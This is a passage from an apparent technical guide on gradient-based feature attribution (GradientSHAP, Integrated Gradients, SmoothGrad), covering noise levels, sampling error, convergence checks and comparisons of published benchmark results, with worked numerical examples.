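The insertion test measures how usefully an attribution ranks pixels. It reveals pixels from the highest-ranked down and tracks the model's confidence, so a higher score is better. IG scores higher than SmoothGrad on all six models, with 0.395 against 0.183 on ResNet101. On overlap with the labelled object, SmoothGrad does better on all six. The insertion result doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because SmoothGrad also lacks IG's path and multiplier. The appendix compares the wrapped version of IG only on stability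 and noise.

The ranking of SmoothGrad and IG can also reverse between studies. In a deletion test on a ResNet-50, where lower is better, Mehrpanah and colleagues report 0.179 for SmoothGrad and 0.204 for IG. In the ERIG study, IG does better than SmoothGrad on deletion for every model. The two studies ranked pixels differently, with Mehrpanah and colleagues using negative gradients.

### Choosing a noise level

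For images, Smilkov and colleagues recommend a noise level of 10 to 20 percent of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values, and this is the usual starting point. That is 0.1 to 0.2 for pixels between 0 and 1, or about 25 to 51 for pixels between 0 and 255. They chose these levels by looking at maps from one network, and they note that the best level depends on the image.

The setting of 0.5 in SHAP's image tutorial is consistent with this. The tutorial first subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation of about 0.225, which stretches the pixel range to about 4.4, so noise of 0.5 is about 11 percent of the range. On images with pixels between 0 and 1, the same setting would be half the range. The value has to change with the scaling, according to a comment in the tutorial's code.

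These levels are only a rough guide for GradientSHAP because they come from methods or examples that add noise in a different place or for a different purpose. SmoothGrad applies its noise at full strength, whereas a GradientSHAP path point gets half of it on average. Raising the level to compensate would also add more noise at the input end of the path, which would widen the gap between the smoothed output and the real one.

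Too little noise may not help at all. Goh and colleagues explain that the noisy copies must be far enough apart to fall in many different linear regions of the network, or the fluctuations in the gradient do not cancel. With too much noise, the copies no longer resemble the input. Goh and colleagues tried levels of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on normalised images, then proposed searching for a separate level for each image, which improved their scores considerably. The search optimised either the map's sensitivity or its smoothness, so some improvement on the chosen score was expected. Separate levels also make it harder to compare the attributions of two images.

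Mehrpanah and colleagues offer a more principled choice, the noise level at which the filter best matches the frequencies present in the model, but on ImageNet it gave a worse deletion score (0.187) than the usual 10 percent (0.157). They also tried averaging over many noise levels, which scored 0.169. Both methods use squared gradients. GradientSHAP could instead average signed attributions over a few levels, and their sum would then involve the average of the smoothed outputs at those levels.

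Noise can also push values out of range. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel of 0.05 falls below zero in 31 percent of draws when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. *AdaptGrad* (2024) adjusts the noise to each feature so that values stay within their bounds with a chosen confidence, such as 95 percent. Clipping the values is simpler, but it shifts the average of the noisy inputs away from the original, and the formula from Stein's lemma no longer applies.

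A sensible first step is to compute the attribution without noise for the input and for a slightly changed copy, using the same random draws for both. If the attribution barely changes, adding noise will help little. Otherwise, the next step is to choose a noise level and compare the model's average output over noisy copies of the input with its output for the original. This comparison needs no gradients. If a classifier gives the original image a probability of 0.95 and the noisy copies an average of 0.60, the attribution explains the 0.60, and the noise is too strong for most purposes. A small difference does not show that the attribution is reliable, as the weather example demonstrates, so it also helps to repeat the attribution at half and double the noise level and to put little trust in signs and rankings that change between levels.

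### Tables, categories and text

SHAP's `local_smoothing` applies a single noise level to every column of a table, and one level rarely suits them all. Noise of 5 is substantial for an age in years and negligible for an income in dollars. Without noise, a column's units would not matter, because they cancel when the gradient is multiplied by the difference from the baseline. Once noise is added, changing the units leaves the attribution the same only if the noise level changes with them. The simplest solution is to standardise the columns to a standard deviation of 1 and explain a model that takes the standardised values.

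Captum accepts a separate noise level for each input array and applies it to every column in that array. This is useful for models that take numerical and categorical features as separate inputs, since `stdevs=(0.1, 0.0)` adds noise only to the first. Similarly, Essafouri and colleagues, working with weather data, added noise only to the variable they were explaining, such as wind at one altitude, and left the other 20 unchanged.

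Categorical features are usually best left without noise. If a column is 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else, a value of 1.08 has no meaning, and the model's gradient there is weak evidence of how owning a home affects the prediction. Even without noise, the path between a homeowner and a non-homeowner still passes through 0.5. Independent noise can also break relationships that always hold between features, such as a total equaling the sum of its parts.

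For text, noise has to be added to the embeddings, because token numbers are just positions in a vocabulary. The scale of embeddings differs between models, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 may be tiny in one and overwhelming in another. Noise also adds up across dimensions, so this level moves a word's embedding by a distance of about 2.8 if it has 768 dimensions. It is useful to check whether the noisy embedding is still closer to the original word than to any other. If it often isn't, the average mixes in the model's response to different words.

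## Setting the number of samples and checking the error

The draws themselves show how much a GradientSHAP attribution varies from run to run. Let $C_i$ be what one draw contributes to feature $i$, and let $s_i$ be its standard deviation. The average of $n$ independent draws then has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}_i = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If $n$ is not very small, about two thirds of runs fall within one standard error of the value that unlimited draws would give, and about 95 percent fall within two.

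### Where the variance of a draw comes from

The variance of one draw is the sum of three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(C_i) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{b,e}\big[\mathrm{Var}_\alpha(C_i)\big]}_{\text{path point}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_b\big[\mathrm{Var}_e(\mathrm{IG}_i(x+e,\,b))\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_b\big(\mathbb{E}_e[\mathrm{IG}_i(x+e,\,b)]\big)}_{\text{baseline}}$$

The path-point part is large if the gradient changes a lot between the baseline and the input. The noise part measures how much Integrated Gradients (IG) varies across noisy copies of the input, and the baseline part measures how much it varies across baselines.

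In the two-feature example without noise, a draw from the baseline $(0, 0)$ contributes $(10\alpha, 2\alpha)$, and a draw from $(1, 3)$ contributes $(5, -2 - 2\alpha)$. A uniform $\alpha$ has a variance of 1/12, so the path-point variance for the first feature is 100/12 with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and 0 with $(1, 3)$, or 4.17 on average. The choice of baseline adds no variance, because both baselines give this feature an attribution of 5. For the second feature, the path-point variance is 0.33 with either baseline, and the choice of baseline adds 4 because the attributions are 1 and −3.

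| Feature | Noise | Path-point part | Noise part | Baseline part | Total variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 4.17 | 0 | 0 | 4.17 | 2.04 |
| Second | None | 0.33 | 0 | 4 | 4.33 | 2.08 |
| First | 0.5 | 5.59 | 7.33 | 0 | 12.92 | 3.59 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 4 | 5.02 | 2.24 |

Without noise, the two features have nearly the same standard deviation, but better path points would improve the estimate only for the first feature, and better coverage of the baselines would improve it only for the second. Adding noise of 0.5 triples the first feature's variance, so reaching the same precision for that feature takes about three times as many draws.

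### Five draws or 200

Without noise, the exact attribution of the second feature is −1. The standard error of the estimate is 0.93 with 5 draws (Captum's default) and 0.15 with 200 (SHAP's default). With 5 draws, the estimate has the wrong sign in 15.5 percent of runs, nearly always because four or all five draws used the baseline $(0, 0)$. With 200 draws, the sign is practically never wrong.

Erion and colleagues tested convergence on a synthetic dataset with correlated features. They explained all 1,000 inputs with different numbers of draws and compared the attributions with those from 1,000 draws. The attributions had settled by 100 to 200 draws, so they used 200 in their benchmarks. Starting with 200 draws is reasonable, but they measured the average difference over all inputs and features, and the attributions for a single prediction can be much less precise than the average.

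The number of rows in the background dataset also limits the accuracy of the attributions. An older SHAP docstring describes 100 rows as good and 1,000 as very good for estimating expected values. If the rows are a random sample from a larger population, the attributions have a sampling error that more draws can't remove. Suppose the two baselines in the example stand for two equally common kinds of customer. With a random sample of 100 customers as the background data, the choice of customers alone gives the second feature's attribution a standard error of 0.2, compared with 0.06 for a sample of 1,000. Repeating the calculation with new seeds doesn't reveal this error, because every run uses the same rows.

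### Evenly spaced path points

In the example, two gradients are enough for the exact answer. Taking $\alpha = 0.5$ on the path from each baseline gives $(5, 1)$ and $(5, -3)$, which average to $(5, -1)$. This midpoint rule is exact here because the model is quadratic.

For other models, one midpoint per baseline is only an approximation, but a grid of evenly spaced points is usually more accurate than random ones if the gradient changes smoothly. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for a variant of IG whose baselines all lie on one line. For smooth models, the error of random sampling with $m$ samples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, and the error of an evenly spaced sum in proportion to $1/m$. That variant needs only a one-dimensional grid, but GradientSHAP also averages over baselines and noise, and a grid over thousands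 of pixels is infeasible.

The position of the points within the grid also matters. The formula in Sundararajan and colleagues uses the right-hand end of each step. For the first feature and the baseline $(0, 0)$, ten such steps give 5.5 instead of 5, and ten left-hand points give 4.5. Midpoints give exactly 5. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* derives an approximate bound on the left-hand error, where $g(\alpha)$ is the quantity being integrated:

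$$|\text{error}| \lesssim \frac{1}{2} \sum_k |g'(\alpha_k)|\,(\alpha_{k+1} - \alpha_k)^2$$

*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) chooses path points to make this bound small, so the points are closer together where the gradient changes quickly.

Evenly spaced path points can be much more accurate than random ones when the model is steep. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 within one stretch covering 1 percent of the path and is flat everywhere else. With one feature and a path of length 1, the gradient is 100 in that stretch and 0 outside it, and the correct attribution is 1. Averaging over 200 random points gives a standard error of 0.70, and in 13 percent of runs every point misses the stretch, so the attribution is 0. With 200 evenly spaced points, exactly two land in the stretch and the attribution is 1. A grid of 50 points is too coarse, because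 either one point or none lands there, which gives an attribution of 2 or 0.

A grid can also give an inaccurate estimate if the gradient fluctuates in step with the spacing, so that every point lands on a peak. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the path into equal intervals and drawing one random point in each. According to *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (2026), which uses stratified sampling to train image generators, the method is unbiased and its variance is never higher than that of independent draws. For the first feature and the baseline $(0, 0)$, the estimate has a standard error of 0.91 with ten independent path points and 0.09 with ten stratified points.

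### One path point per baseline

The same idea applies to the baselines. If $D$ is small enough, using every baseline equally often removes the baseline part of the variance. For the second feature this cuts the variance from 4.33 to 0.33, so 200 balanced draws are as precise as 2,600 independent ones.

With a large $D$, the choice is between more baselines and more path points on each. Let $V_b$ be the baseline part of the variance and $V_p$ the path-point part, and leave out noise. With $K$ independent path points on each of $n/K$ random baselines, the variance of the average is

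$$\frac{K V_b + V_p}{n}$$

For a fixed number of gradients, this is smallest at $K = 1$. With 200 gradients, the second feature's standard error is 0.15 using one path point per baseline and 0.45 using ten path points on each of 20 baselines.

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, also say that Expected Gradients (EG) does well with one path point per baseline, but for a different reason. Along a straight path, each feature changes at a constant rate equal to its input value minus its baseline value. One path point therefore gives this multiplier exactly, and only the gradient needs averaging.

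The method of Michiels and colleagues bends the path to follow known causes and effects among the features, such as a gene that regulates another gene. The rate of change then varies along the path, and they estimate it from the difference between neighbouring points, which is less accurate when the points are widely spaced. In a synthetic test with known causal effects, their many-baseline version ranked features less accurately than their single-baseline version with the same number of gradient evaluations. They attribute this to having fewer points on each path. The result is therefore not a reason to add path points in ordinary GradientSHAP, where the path is straight.

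Stratified path points change the calculation because their error falls faster than that of independent points as points are added. If the contribution changes linearly along the path, two stratified points per baseline are better than one whenever $V_b$ is less than three quarters of $V_p$. This condition holds for the first feature in the example but not the second.

### What the convergence delta measures

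With `return_convergence_delta=True`, Captum returns a delta for every draw. Each delta is the difference between the sum of that draw's contributions and the change in output from its baseline to its noisy input. The two are close only when averaged over many draws, although the documentation says that they "must be very close". In the example, the contributions from the baseline $(0, 0)$ sum to $12\alpha$ and the output rises by 6, so a single delta can be anywhere between −6 and 6.

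Users should therefore average the signed deltas for each input. For ten images with five draws each, Captum returns 50 deltas, and the first five belong to the first image. Averaging the absolute values doesn't work because, in the example, that average stays near 1.75 however many draws there are. The delta has no useful meaning with `multiply_by_inputs=False`.

Even the averaged delta misses some errors. It compares each draw with its own baseline, so it doesn't show whether the draws used some baselines too often. If every draw used $(0, 0)$, the average delta would still tend to 0, but the second feature's attribution would tend to 1 instead of −1. A better check compares the sum of the attributions with the output at $x$ minus the average output over all of $D$. In the example, the sum should be close to $6 - 2 = 4$. This check takes one model evaluation per baseline and no extra gradients.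 With 200 independent draws, the sum has a standard error of 0.23, so a sum of 4.2 is within one standard error of the expected value. With noise switched on, the check uses the smoothed model's output in place of the output at $x$.

### A correct total with wrong attributions

Attributions can pass this check and still be inaccurate, because errors in different features can cancel. For $f = x_1^3 - x_2^3$ with the input $(1, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, the output is 0 at both ends, and the correct attributions are 1 and −1. A single draw at $\alpha = 0.9$ gives 2.43 and −2.43. The two contributions sum to 0 at every point on the path, so the delta is always 0, however large the errors are.

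For IG on a grid, *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the error in the total equals the numerical error in integrating the sum of the contributions. The theorem justifies using the total to check that integral, but not the separate integral for each feature.

The pattern of attributions can also settle before the total does. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, compares IG maps computed with $m$ and $2m$ steps on two groups of 50 predictions. The maps from 4 and 8 steps were already well correlated, although the error in the total at 4 steps sometimes exceeded 5 percent. Correlation ignores scale, so attributions that are all 10 percent too small would still correlate perfectly with the correct ones. The tool uses 4 steps by default for speed, but its developers recommend 8 to anyone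 running it on their own graphics processor.

A doubling test also works for GradientSHAP, but the two runs should use separate draws. If the longer run includes the shorter one, half of its draws are shared, and the results agree more closely than those of independent runs would. A simple alternative is to split the draws in half and compare the two averages. For each feature, their difference is typically about twice the standard error of the combined average.

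### Getting standard errors from SHAP and Captum

SHAP has a `return_variances` option, but the documentation doesn't define what it returns. In the library's published code, it returns the variance of the draws divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Dividing this value by $\sqrt{n}$ again gives the variance of the average, and the square root of that is the standard error. For the second feature with 200 draws, the returned value would be about 0.31, while the standard error is 0.15. Since the formula is undocumented and could change, it is safer to run the explainer ten times with different seeds and compute the standard deviation of each feature's attribution. This estimates the standard error of a single run, and the standard error of the ten-run average is about 3.2 times smaller.

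Captum returns only the average over its draws. To see the individual draws, a user can pass a batch of 200 identical copies of the input with `n_samples=1`. Each copy gets its own baseline and path point, so the call returns 200 separate draws. Their average is the attribution, and their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{200}$ is the standard error. The batch uses the same number of gradients as one call with `n_samples=200`.

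### Gradient evaluations compared

Most of the computing time goes into gradients, so counting them is a fair way to compare methods. These are the counts for one input and one model output:

| Calculation | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies | 50 |
| IG with 50 to 300 steps | 50 to 300 |
| SmoothGrad around IG, 50 noisy copies with 200 steps each | 10,000 |
| IG from each of 100 baselines, 200 steps each | 20,000 |
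| GradientSHAP with $n$ draws | $n$ |

The number of steps that IG needs depends on the network. bips-hb's *Direct Torch Gradient Methods*, a tutorial for R users, uses 50 steps in its example and checks the total afterwards. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) compared attributions from 128 and 300 steps on AlexNet, an early image classifier, and found 128 sufficient. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. For language models, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral and 1,000 for Qwen, based on the error in the total. When a model's gradient changes a lot along the path, GradientSHAP will usually need many draws too, because the path-point variance is high.

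The 10,000 evaluations come from the settings in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, which notes that averaging over noisy copies multiplies the number of copies by the number of path points per integral. Most of these evaluations are unnecessary because the method computes every integral precisely and then averages only 50 noisy copies. In the two-feature example with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and noise of 0.5, GradientSHAP needs only about 151 gradients to match that method's precision for the first feature. The reduction depends on the model and is smaller where the path-point variance is much larger than the noise variance.

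*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) recommends comparing any more complicated variance reduction method with simply drawing more samples. Balancing the baselines and stratifying the path points are easily worthwhile by this standard because they need no extra gradients.

### When to stop

*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* lists fixed seeds, standard errors and the error in the total as checks for GradientSHAP. For Permutation SHAP, the same paper suggests sampling until the standard errors fall below thresholds set in advance. That rule suits GradientSHAP as well, with a trial run to estimate how many draws it will take:

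1. Choose the largest acceptable standard error $t$, in units of the model's output. For a loan model, this might be half a percentage point of default risk.
2. Make 200 independent draws and calculate the standard deviation $s_i$ for each feature that matters to the question.
3. Calculate $n = (s_i / t)^2$ for each of these features and take the largest result. If a feature has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, for example, it needs $(8 / 0.5)^2 = 256$ draws.
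4. Make that many fresh draws and recalculate the standard errors. Starting again avoids stopping early because the trial draws happened to look unusually consistent.
5. Compare the sum of the attributions with the expected total, using the average output over all of $D$. If the gap is more than about two standard errors of the sum, or if any feature's standard error is still above $t$, double $n$ and repeat steps 4 and 5.

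The standard error of the sum must be calculated from each draw's total contribution. Combining the features' separate standard errors gives the wrong answer, because all the features in a draw share the same baseline and path point. The formula $s_i / \sqrt{n}$ assumes independent draws, so for balanced or stratified sampling it is better to repeat the whole calculation with several seeds and use the spread between runs.

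The check in step 5 can reveal a failure that the standard errors don't show. In the steep model above, if all 200 random draws fall outside the steep stretch, the attribution is 0 with an estimated standard error of 0. The check exposes the problem because the attributions sum to 0 instead of the expected 1. More draws will eventually land in the steep stretch, but a fine grid will reach it sooner.

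To rank two features, the user needs the error of the difference between their attributions, calculated draw by draw like the error of the sum. In an image with 10,000 pixels, about 450 attributions would lie more than two standard errors from zero by chance, even if every true attribution were zero. Summing the attributions in each region within every draw leaves far fewer values to judge, and these totals are usually closer to what the user wants to know.

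## Choosing between GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients (IG) explains the difference between the model's output for an input and its output for one chosen reference. Without added noise, GradientSHAP explains the difference from the model's average output over the baselines. The choice depends first on which difference needs explaining, and this is obvious in some applications.

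### One earlier forecast or an average of several

US banks regularly forecast their credit losses for a Federal Reserve capital review and for their own accounts. When the forecast changes, risk managers need to know how much each changed input contributed. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* uses the earlier run's inputs as the IG baseline, so the attributions add up to the change in the forecast.

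Suppose a very simple forecast multiplies the default rate by the loan balance:

| Run | Default rate | Balance (million dollars) | Forecast loss (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 3% | 120 | 3.6 |
| Previous | 2% | 100 | 2.0 |
| Stress scenario | 4% | 90 | 3.6 |

The forecast has risen by 1.6 million dollars since the previous run. On the straight line between those two runs, the balance averages 110 million and the default rate averages 2.5 percent. IG attributes 1.1 million of the rise to the default rate, which is its increase of 1 percentage point times 110 million. It attributes the other 0.5 million to the balance, which is 2.5 percent of its 20 million increase.

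Banks often use a simpler method called a walk, in which an analyst replaces one input at a time and records each change in the forecast. The attributions depend on the order in which the inputs are replaced. If the default rate changes first, it is assigned 1.0 million and the balance 0.6 million. If the balance changes first, the default rate is assigned 1.2 million and the balance 0.4 million. IG does not require an order, and in this example its attributions are the averages of those from the two walks, which are also the Shapley values.

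Now suppose the baseline distribution $D$ contains the previous run and the stress scenario in equal parts. Starting from the stress scenario, the default rate gets −1.05 million and the balance gets 1.05 million. Averaged over both baselines, the default rate gets 0.025 million and the balance gets 0.775 million. These add up to 0.8 million, the difference between the new forecast and the average of the other two. The default rate now gets almost nothing because 3 percent is the average of 2 and 4 percent.

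Both attributions are correct, but a manager who asked why the forecast rose since last time would be badly misled by the second.

If $D$ contains only the previous run, GradientSHAP without noise is a random estimate of IG. With 200 draws, its figure for the default rate would typically be off by about 4,000 dollars. Because this model is quadratic, IG gets the exact figure from one gradient at the midpoint of the path. Random path points have no advantage here and make the figures harder to reproduce in an audit.

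Real forecasting systems also have inputs that neither method can handle. The loans in the portfolio or the version of the code may change between runs, and a point halfway between two versions has no meaning. Banks also sort continuous quantities such as balances into bands. The gradient is zero within a band, so both methods give a banded input no credit even when crossing a boundary changed the forecast. Adding noise does not help, because the gradient at each noisy copy is still zero.

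For these inputs, *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* recommends Shapley values calculated from actual runs on combinations of old and new inputs. Ten inputs give 1,024 combinations, two of which are the existing runs. Grouping the inputs reduces this number. The paper's comparison of the methods is theoretical, with no experimental results.

### What the side-by-side studies ran

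When there is no natural baseline, it would help to know which method gives more accurate attributions. Studies comparing the two are harder to interpret than they appear from their results tables, because one of the methods tested is often a special case of GradientSHAP or a different method altogether.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) and *FRInGe* both compared IG with Expected Gradients (EG), which is GradientSHAP without the added noise. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution* (Pandey, Katariya and colleagues, 2026) tested GradientSHAP on recommendation systems, and *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* tested it on image classifiers. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) applied "SHAP"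 to a neural network using the SHAP library's DeepExplainer, not GradientSHAP. DeepExplainer passes differences from the background data back through the network layer by layer, without random path points.

| Study | Method compared with IG | Its baselines | Its sampling | Its noise | Setup for IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | EG | 200 training images | Number of draws not given | None mentioned | Black image |
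| *FRInGe* | EG | 8 images from a fixed pool | 16 path points per baseline | None mentioned | Baseline not given in the list of methods |
| Pandey and colleagues | GradientSHAP | 4 references, all zeros | 20 draws | Off | Zeros, 20 steps |
| *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* | GradientSHAP | Not given in the method description | Not given there | Described, but without a level | Not given there |
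| Xie and Al-Moubayed | DeepExplainer | 100 training rows | No random path points | None | Mean of the same 100 rows, 50 steps |

None of the results below compares GradientSHAP with and without noise, so they can't show what the noise contributes.

The recommendation study is the clearest case of a misleading name. Its GradientSHAP used four identical references and no noise, so it estimated the same attribution as the study's IG, but with random path points. If the gradient rises from zero at a constant rate along the path, 20 random points give a typical error of 13 percent, while 20 midpoints give none. The study can therefore show the effect of random path points, but not of random baselines.

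### Image classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing all the birds against sky and all the dogs in a bamboo forest. The network learned to use the background. When shown only backgrounds, it still gave the matching label 97 percent of the time. A good attribution for this network should therefore highlight the background.

Attributions from Integrated Gradients scored 0.70, and those from Expected Gradients 0.63, on visual similarity to a mask that put all the importance on the background. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and these scores are averages over 190 images, with standard errors of about 0.02. Both methods scored 0.85 against a second mask, which weighted the background by an attribution computed without the animal.

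EG's lower score on the first mask may come from its baselines. If the 200 training images had the same artificial backgrounds, about half of them would match the background of the explained image. With those baselines, any credit would go mostly to the animals, and the background would get little or none. A black image doesn't have this problem. Baselines from the opposite class would avoid it too, and they would help explain why the network chose "dog" over "bird", which is the natural question here.

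The same study tested whether attributions reveal wrongly labelled training images. With every method, the maps for an image looked much the same whether the network had trained on the right label or the wrong one. Choosing between GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients would therefore make no difference for finding labelling errors.

*FRInGe* introduces its own variant of IG and compares it with ten other methods, including IG and EG, on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs and six networks. Each cell below gives the IG score first and the EG score second:

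| Network | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion with magnitudes (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.647 / 0.634 | 0.673 / 0.648 | 0.271 / 0.267 | 0.032 / 0.022 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.415 / 0.398 | 0.443 / 0.423 | 0.178 / 0.165 | 0.104 / 0.063 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.481 / 0.482 | 0.516 / 0.507 | 0.226 / 0.205 | 0.232 / 0.165 |
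| ResNet-101 | 0.570 / 0.572 | 0.577 / 0.562 | 0.278 / 0.261 | 0.189 / 0.129 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.587 / 0.596 | 0.588 / 0.575 | 0.324 / 0.296 | 0.192 / 0.121 |
| VGG-19 | 0.450 / 0.423 | 0.479 / 0.439 | 0.170 / 0.165 | 0.419 / 0.367 |

Insertion and deletion are the pixel-ranking tests from the earlier sections. The magnitude version also checks whether the share of attribution revealed matches the share of confidence regained. IG scores better on that version for all six networks, EG scores better on deletion and infidelity for all six, and each scores better on ordinary insertion for three.

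Most of the differences are small. For deletion, the 95 percent intervals of the two methods overlap on every network, but all six differences are in the same direction, which is some evidence that the methods do differ.

The gap in infidelity is larger, but it is a poor reason to prefer EG. The test adds a small random change $\delta$ to the image, multiplies it by the attribution $\Phi$, and compares the result with the actual change in output:

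$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\big(\delta \cdot \Phi - (f(x) - f(x - \delta))\big)^2\Big] \approx s^2\,\|\Phi - \nabla f(x)\|^2$$

$s$ is the standard deviation of the random change. The approximation holds when the change is small enough for the model to be nearly linear. Under that approximation, the plain gradient gets a perfect score. An attribution over the distance to a baseline isn't meant to equal the gradient, and it has different units. Smaller values alone can also improve a map's score. On ResNet-18, five different methods all score 0.057 or 0.058, which may be about what a map of zeros would get. EG's maps probably have smaller values than IG's because contributions from different baselines partly cancel.

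The comparison also puts EG at a disadvantage by using only eight baselines for its 128 gradients. Using one baseline per gradient would cut the random error from the choice of baselines to a quarter, so these results may understate how well EG can do.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* has the most direct comparison on medical images. For 11 networks trained or fine-tuned on each of three image sets, it measures the share of the highest-ranked pixels that fall inside a region people had marked. A random ranking would score roughly the share of the image that the region covers.

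| Images | Share of image marked | GradientSHAP | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 18.1% | 0.198 to 0.233 | 0.201 to 0.235 |
| Cats and dogs | 29.7% | 0.325 to 0.356 | 0.328 to 0.358 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 1.4% | 0.016 to 0.031 | 0.018 to 0.032 |

The two methods' scores never differ by more than 0.004 on any one network. IG does better in 25 of the 33 comparisons and ties in 4, so there may be a real difference, but it is far too small to matter. We would expect scores this close if both methods used the same baseline, though the method description is unclear on this.

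Both methods also score close to the random level, and on the COVID-19 images the plain gradient beats both for every network. The test doesn't show whether the attributions missed what the networks used or the networks used something outside the marked regions. Either way, the near-tie is only weak evidence that the two methods are equally good.

### Recommendations, time series and language models

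Pandey and colleagues used IG and GradientSHAP to explain which of a user's past interactions led to a prediction, on a short-video dataset and a film-ratings dataset. They sorted the interactions by attribution into 20 groups, removed one group at a time, and correlated the groups' average attributions with the predicted probability after removal, where −1 is the best possible result. IG's correlation was below −0.9 in every setting. GradientSHAP's was below −0.8 on the video dataset, with histories of both 100 and 1,000 interactions.

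GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients estimate the same attribution, so any gap between them comes from where they place the path points. The averages also cover all the test users, which removes much of the random error in GradientSHAP, but someone who explains a single recommendation with 20 draws gets all of that error.

The study also deleted 5 to 25 percent of the interactions at random and measured how much the attributions of the remaining ones changed. IG and GradientSHAP were among the three most stable methods. Since both used the same baseline, this doesn't show that random baselines improve stability.

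For time series, *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) found only small differences between SHAP explanations with an all-zeros baseline and those with an average baseline. In preliminary experiments, using a set of random training samples as the baseline did marginally better but took much more computation. GradientSHAP would avoid the extra computation, though its attributions may vary more between runs. The study explained segments of each series, so its results may not carry over to gradients at single time points.

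*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) builds random baselines from the time series itself, keeping some stretches at their real values and setting the rest to zero. Ordinary IG with a zero baseline scales the whole series by the same factor, so it never tests the model with one stretch removed and its neighbours intact. In a test on predicting patient deaths from hospital records, the new method scored 0.366 and IG scored 0.342, each plus or minus 0.021.

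A GradientSHAP user could supply baselines of this kind, but the attributions would differ. Jang and colleagues average a point's attribution only over the baselines that set that point to zero. GradientSHAP would also average over the baselines that keep the point, which contribute zero. If half the baselines keep each point, the GradientSHAP attributions are half as large. They still add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines.

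Xie and Al-Moubayed used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a language model's internal activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Using 116 such features from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, they trained a small network to predict whether a film review is positive, and attributed the network's output to the features. Then they increased each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

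The rank correlation between a feature's importance and its measured effect was 0.279 for SHAP and 0.278 for IG, so both methods were weak guides to which features matter. Neither reliably predicted the direction of the effect, since the correlations were −0.157 for SHAP and −0.046 for IG, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. This may be partly because the attributions explain the small network, while the experiment changes GPT-2 itself.

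The tie suggests that 100 separate reviews were no better as a reference than their average, but the two methods also calculate attributions differently. With a linear classifier in place of the small network, SHAP and IG give identical attributions, both with an importance correlation of 0.256, so that case cannot distinguish between them. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose the average review as IG's baseline because about 87 percent of the features in a typical review are zero and would match a baseline of zeros.

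Another of their tests also bears on the question of which gap to explain. They edited sentences and checked whether the attributions picked out the features that the edit had changed. The attributions scored 0.792 when they added a clause with a clear sentiment, but only 0.520 when they deleted the only sentiment word, where 0.5 is chance. They suggest the second score was lower because a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

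The choice of reference may also contribute. They compared every edited sentence with average training reviews. If a feature is usually zero, it is still close to its average after a deletion switches it off. They were right not to use the original sentence as the reference, because that would have made the test circular. But someone who wants to know what a deletion did should run IG from the original sentence, just as the bank should run it from the previous forecast.

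### How a removal test can favour one baseline

Most of these comparisons remove features and watch the output. The test has to put something in place of a removed feature, and the replacement can decide which method wins. Take the model $f = x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(3, 2)$, where the features average 2.5 and 0 over $D$:

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| IG from (0, 0) | 3 | 2 |
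| EG with baselines from $D$ | 0.5 | 2 |
| Fall in output when the feature becomes 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Fall in output when the feature takes its average value | 0.5 | 2 |

For the same model and input, if removing a feature means setting it to zero, the first feature matters more and IG ranks the features correctly. If it means setting the feature to its average, the second matters more and EG ranks them correctly. In nonlinear models, the match between baseline and replacement is not exact, but the method whose baseline resembles the replacement still has an advantage.

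Drawing the replacements at random from $D$ doesn't make the test neutral either. In the example, the average fall in output would again be 0.5 and 2, which favours EG. The choice of replacement, like the choice of baseline, has to depend on the question being asked. A removal test is therefore useful for checking a method whose reference someone has already justified, but not for choosing the reference.

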